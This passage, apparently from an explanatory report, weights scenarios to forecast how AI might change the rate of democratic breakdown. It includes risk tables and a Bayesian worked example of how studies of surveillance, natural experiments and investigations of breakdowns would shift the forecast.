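ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − yearly rate)^10

A forecaster who doesn't know how AI affects the rate can assign weights to several possibilities. The weights here are a judgement. Most of the weight goes to no effect, because no study has yet established that AI changes the rate. Some goes to a tripling, because past data cannot rule out the argument from rulers' dependence on people.

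| Effect of AI on the breakdown rate | Yearly rate | Ten-year risk | Weight | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 14.0% | 70% | 9.8 |
| Raises it by half | 2.25% | 20.4% | 20% | 4.1 |
| Triples it | 4.5% | 36.9% | 10% | 3.7 |
| **Forecast** | | | | **17.6%** |

Among 90 such democracies, this means about 16 breakdowns in ten years instead of 13. AI adds 3.6 percentage points to the risk. Nearly two thirds of that increase comes from the possibility of a tripling, which has a weight of only 10 percent and is the scenario with the least evidence.

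The forecast also depends on the choice of dataset. With V-Dem's yearly rate of 2.2 percent, the ten-year risk is 19.9 percent even if AI has no effect, so changing the dataset moves the forecast more than adding AI does. If AI affects the rate only after five years, the forecast falls to 15.9 percent. The table also leaves out the possibility that AI protects democracy, for example by helping journalists find corruption in public records. Moving 10 points of weight from "no effect" to a halving of the rate lowers the forecast to 16.9 percent.

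### How new evidence would change the forecast

A result should shift weight towards the possibilities under which it was more likely:

new weight = old weight × chance of the result under that possibility / sum of the same product for all possibilities

The study of systems that police switched on at different dates might find that protests fell. It could easily find this even if AI has no effect on democratic breakdown, because a government can suppress protests that would never have threatened the regime. The chance of this finding might be 40 percent if AI has no effect, 60 percent if it raises the breakdown rate by half and 80 percent if it triples the rate. Multiplying these chances by the earlier weights of 70, 20 and 10 percent gives 0.28, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.48. Dividing each product by 0.48 gives new weights of 58, 25 and 17 percent, and the forecast rises from 17.6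 to 19.4 percent.

The next table does the same for each kind of evidence, again with illustrative chances. Each group of three numbers refers to no effect, a 50% increase and a tripling, in that order. Some weights don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Result that would support the claim | Chance of the result, % | Weights if it appears, % | Forecast | Weights if it does not, % | Forecast |
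|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link in the chain raises the risk | 20 / 40 / 60 | 50 / 29 / 21 | 20.7% | 78 / 17 / 6 | 16.4% |
| Access to AI harms opinion or participation in a natural experiment | 30 / 40 / 50 | 62 / 24 / 15 | 18.9% | 74 / 18 / 8 | 16.9% |
| Protests fall when police switch systems on | 40 / 60 / 80 | 58 / 25 / 17 | 19.4% | 81 / 15 / 4 | 15.9% |
| Investigators blame AI for at least 3 of 10 breakdowns | 7 / 42 / 77 | 23 / 40 / 37 | 24.9% | 83 / 15 / 3 | 15.6% |
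| Registered forecasts that include AI score better | 30 / 50 / 70 | 55 / 26 / 18 | 19.9% | 79 / 16 / 5 | 16.2% |

Natural experiments change the forecast least because, although they may have the best designs, they measure outcomes only distantly related to regime change. Studies of actual breakdowns change it most. If AI raises the breakdown rate by half, a third of all breakdowns would not have happened without it (0.5 / 1.5). If AI triples the rate, that share rises to two thirds. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that investigators recognise half of the breakdowns that needed AI to happen and wrongly blame AI for one in ten of the rest.

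If investigators instead wrongly blame AI in three cases out of ten, the same finding is much less informative. They would have a 62 percent chance of blaming AI for at least three of the ten breakdowns even if it caused none, and the forecast would rise only to 18.5 percent. Ten breakdowns would also take about seven years at the normal rate.

A forecaster combining results should not count the same data twice. If the estimate for one link in the chain comes from the study of switched-on systems, the two supporting results in the table rest partly on the same data. Treating them as independent would raise the forecast to 23.2 percent, but the chain alone supports only 20.7 percent.
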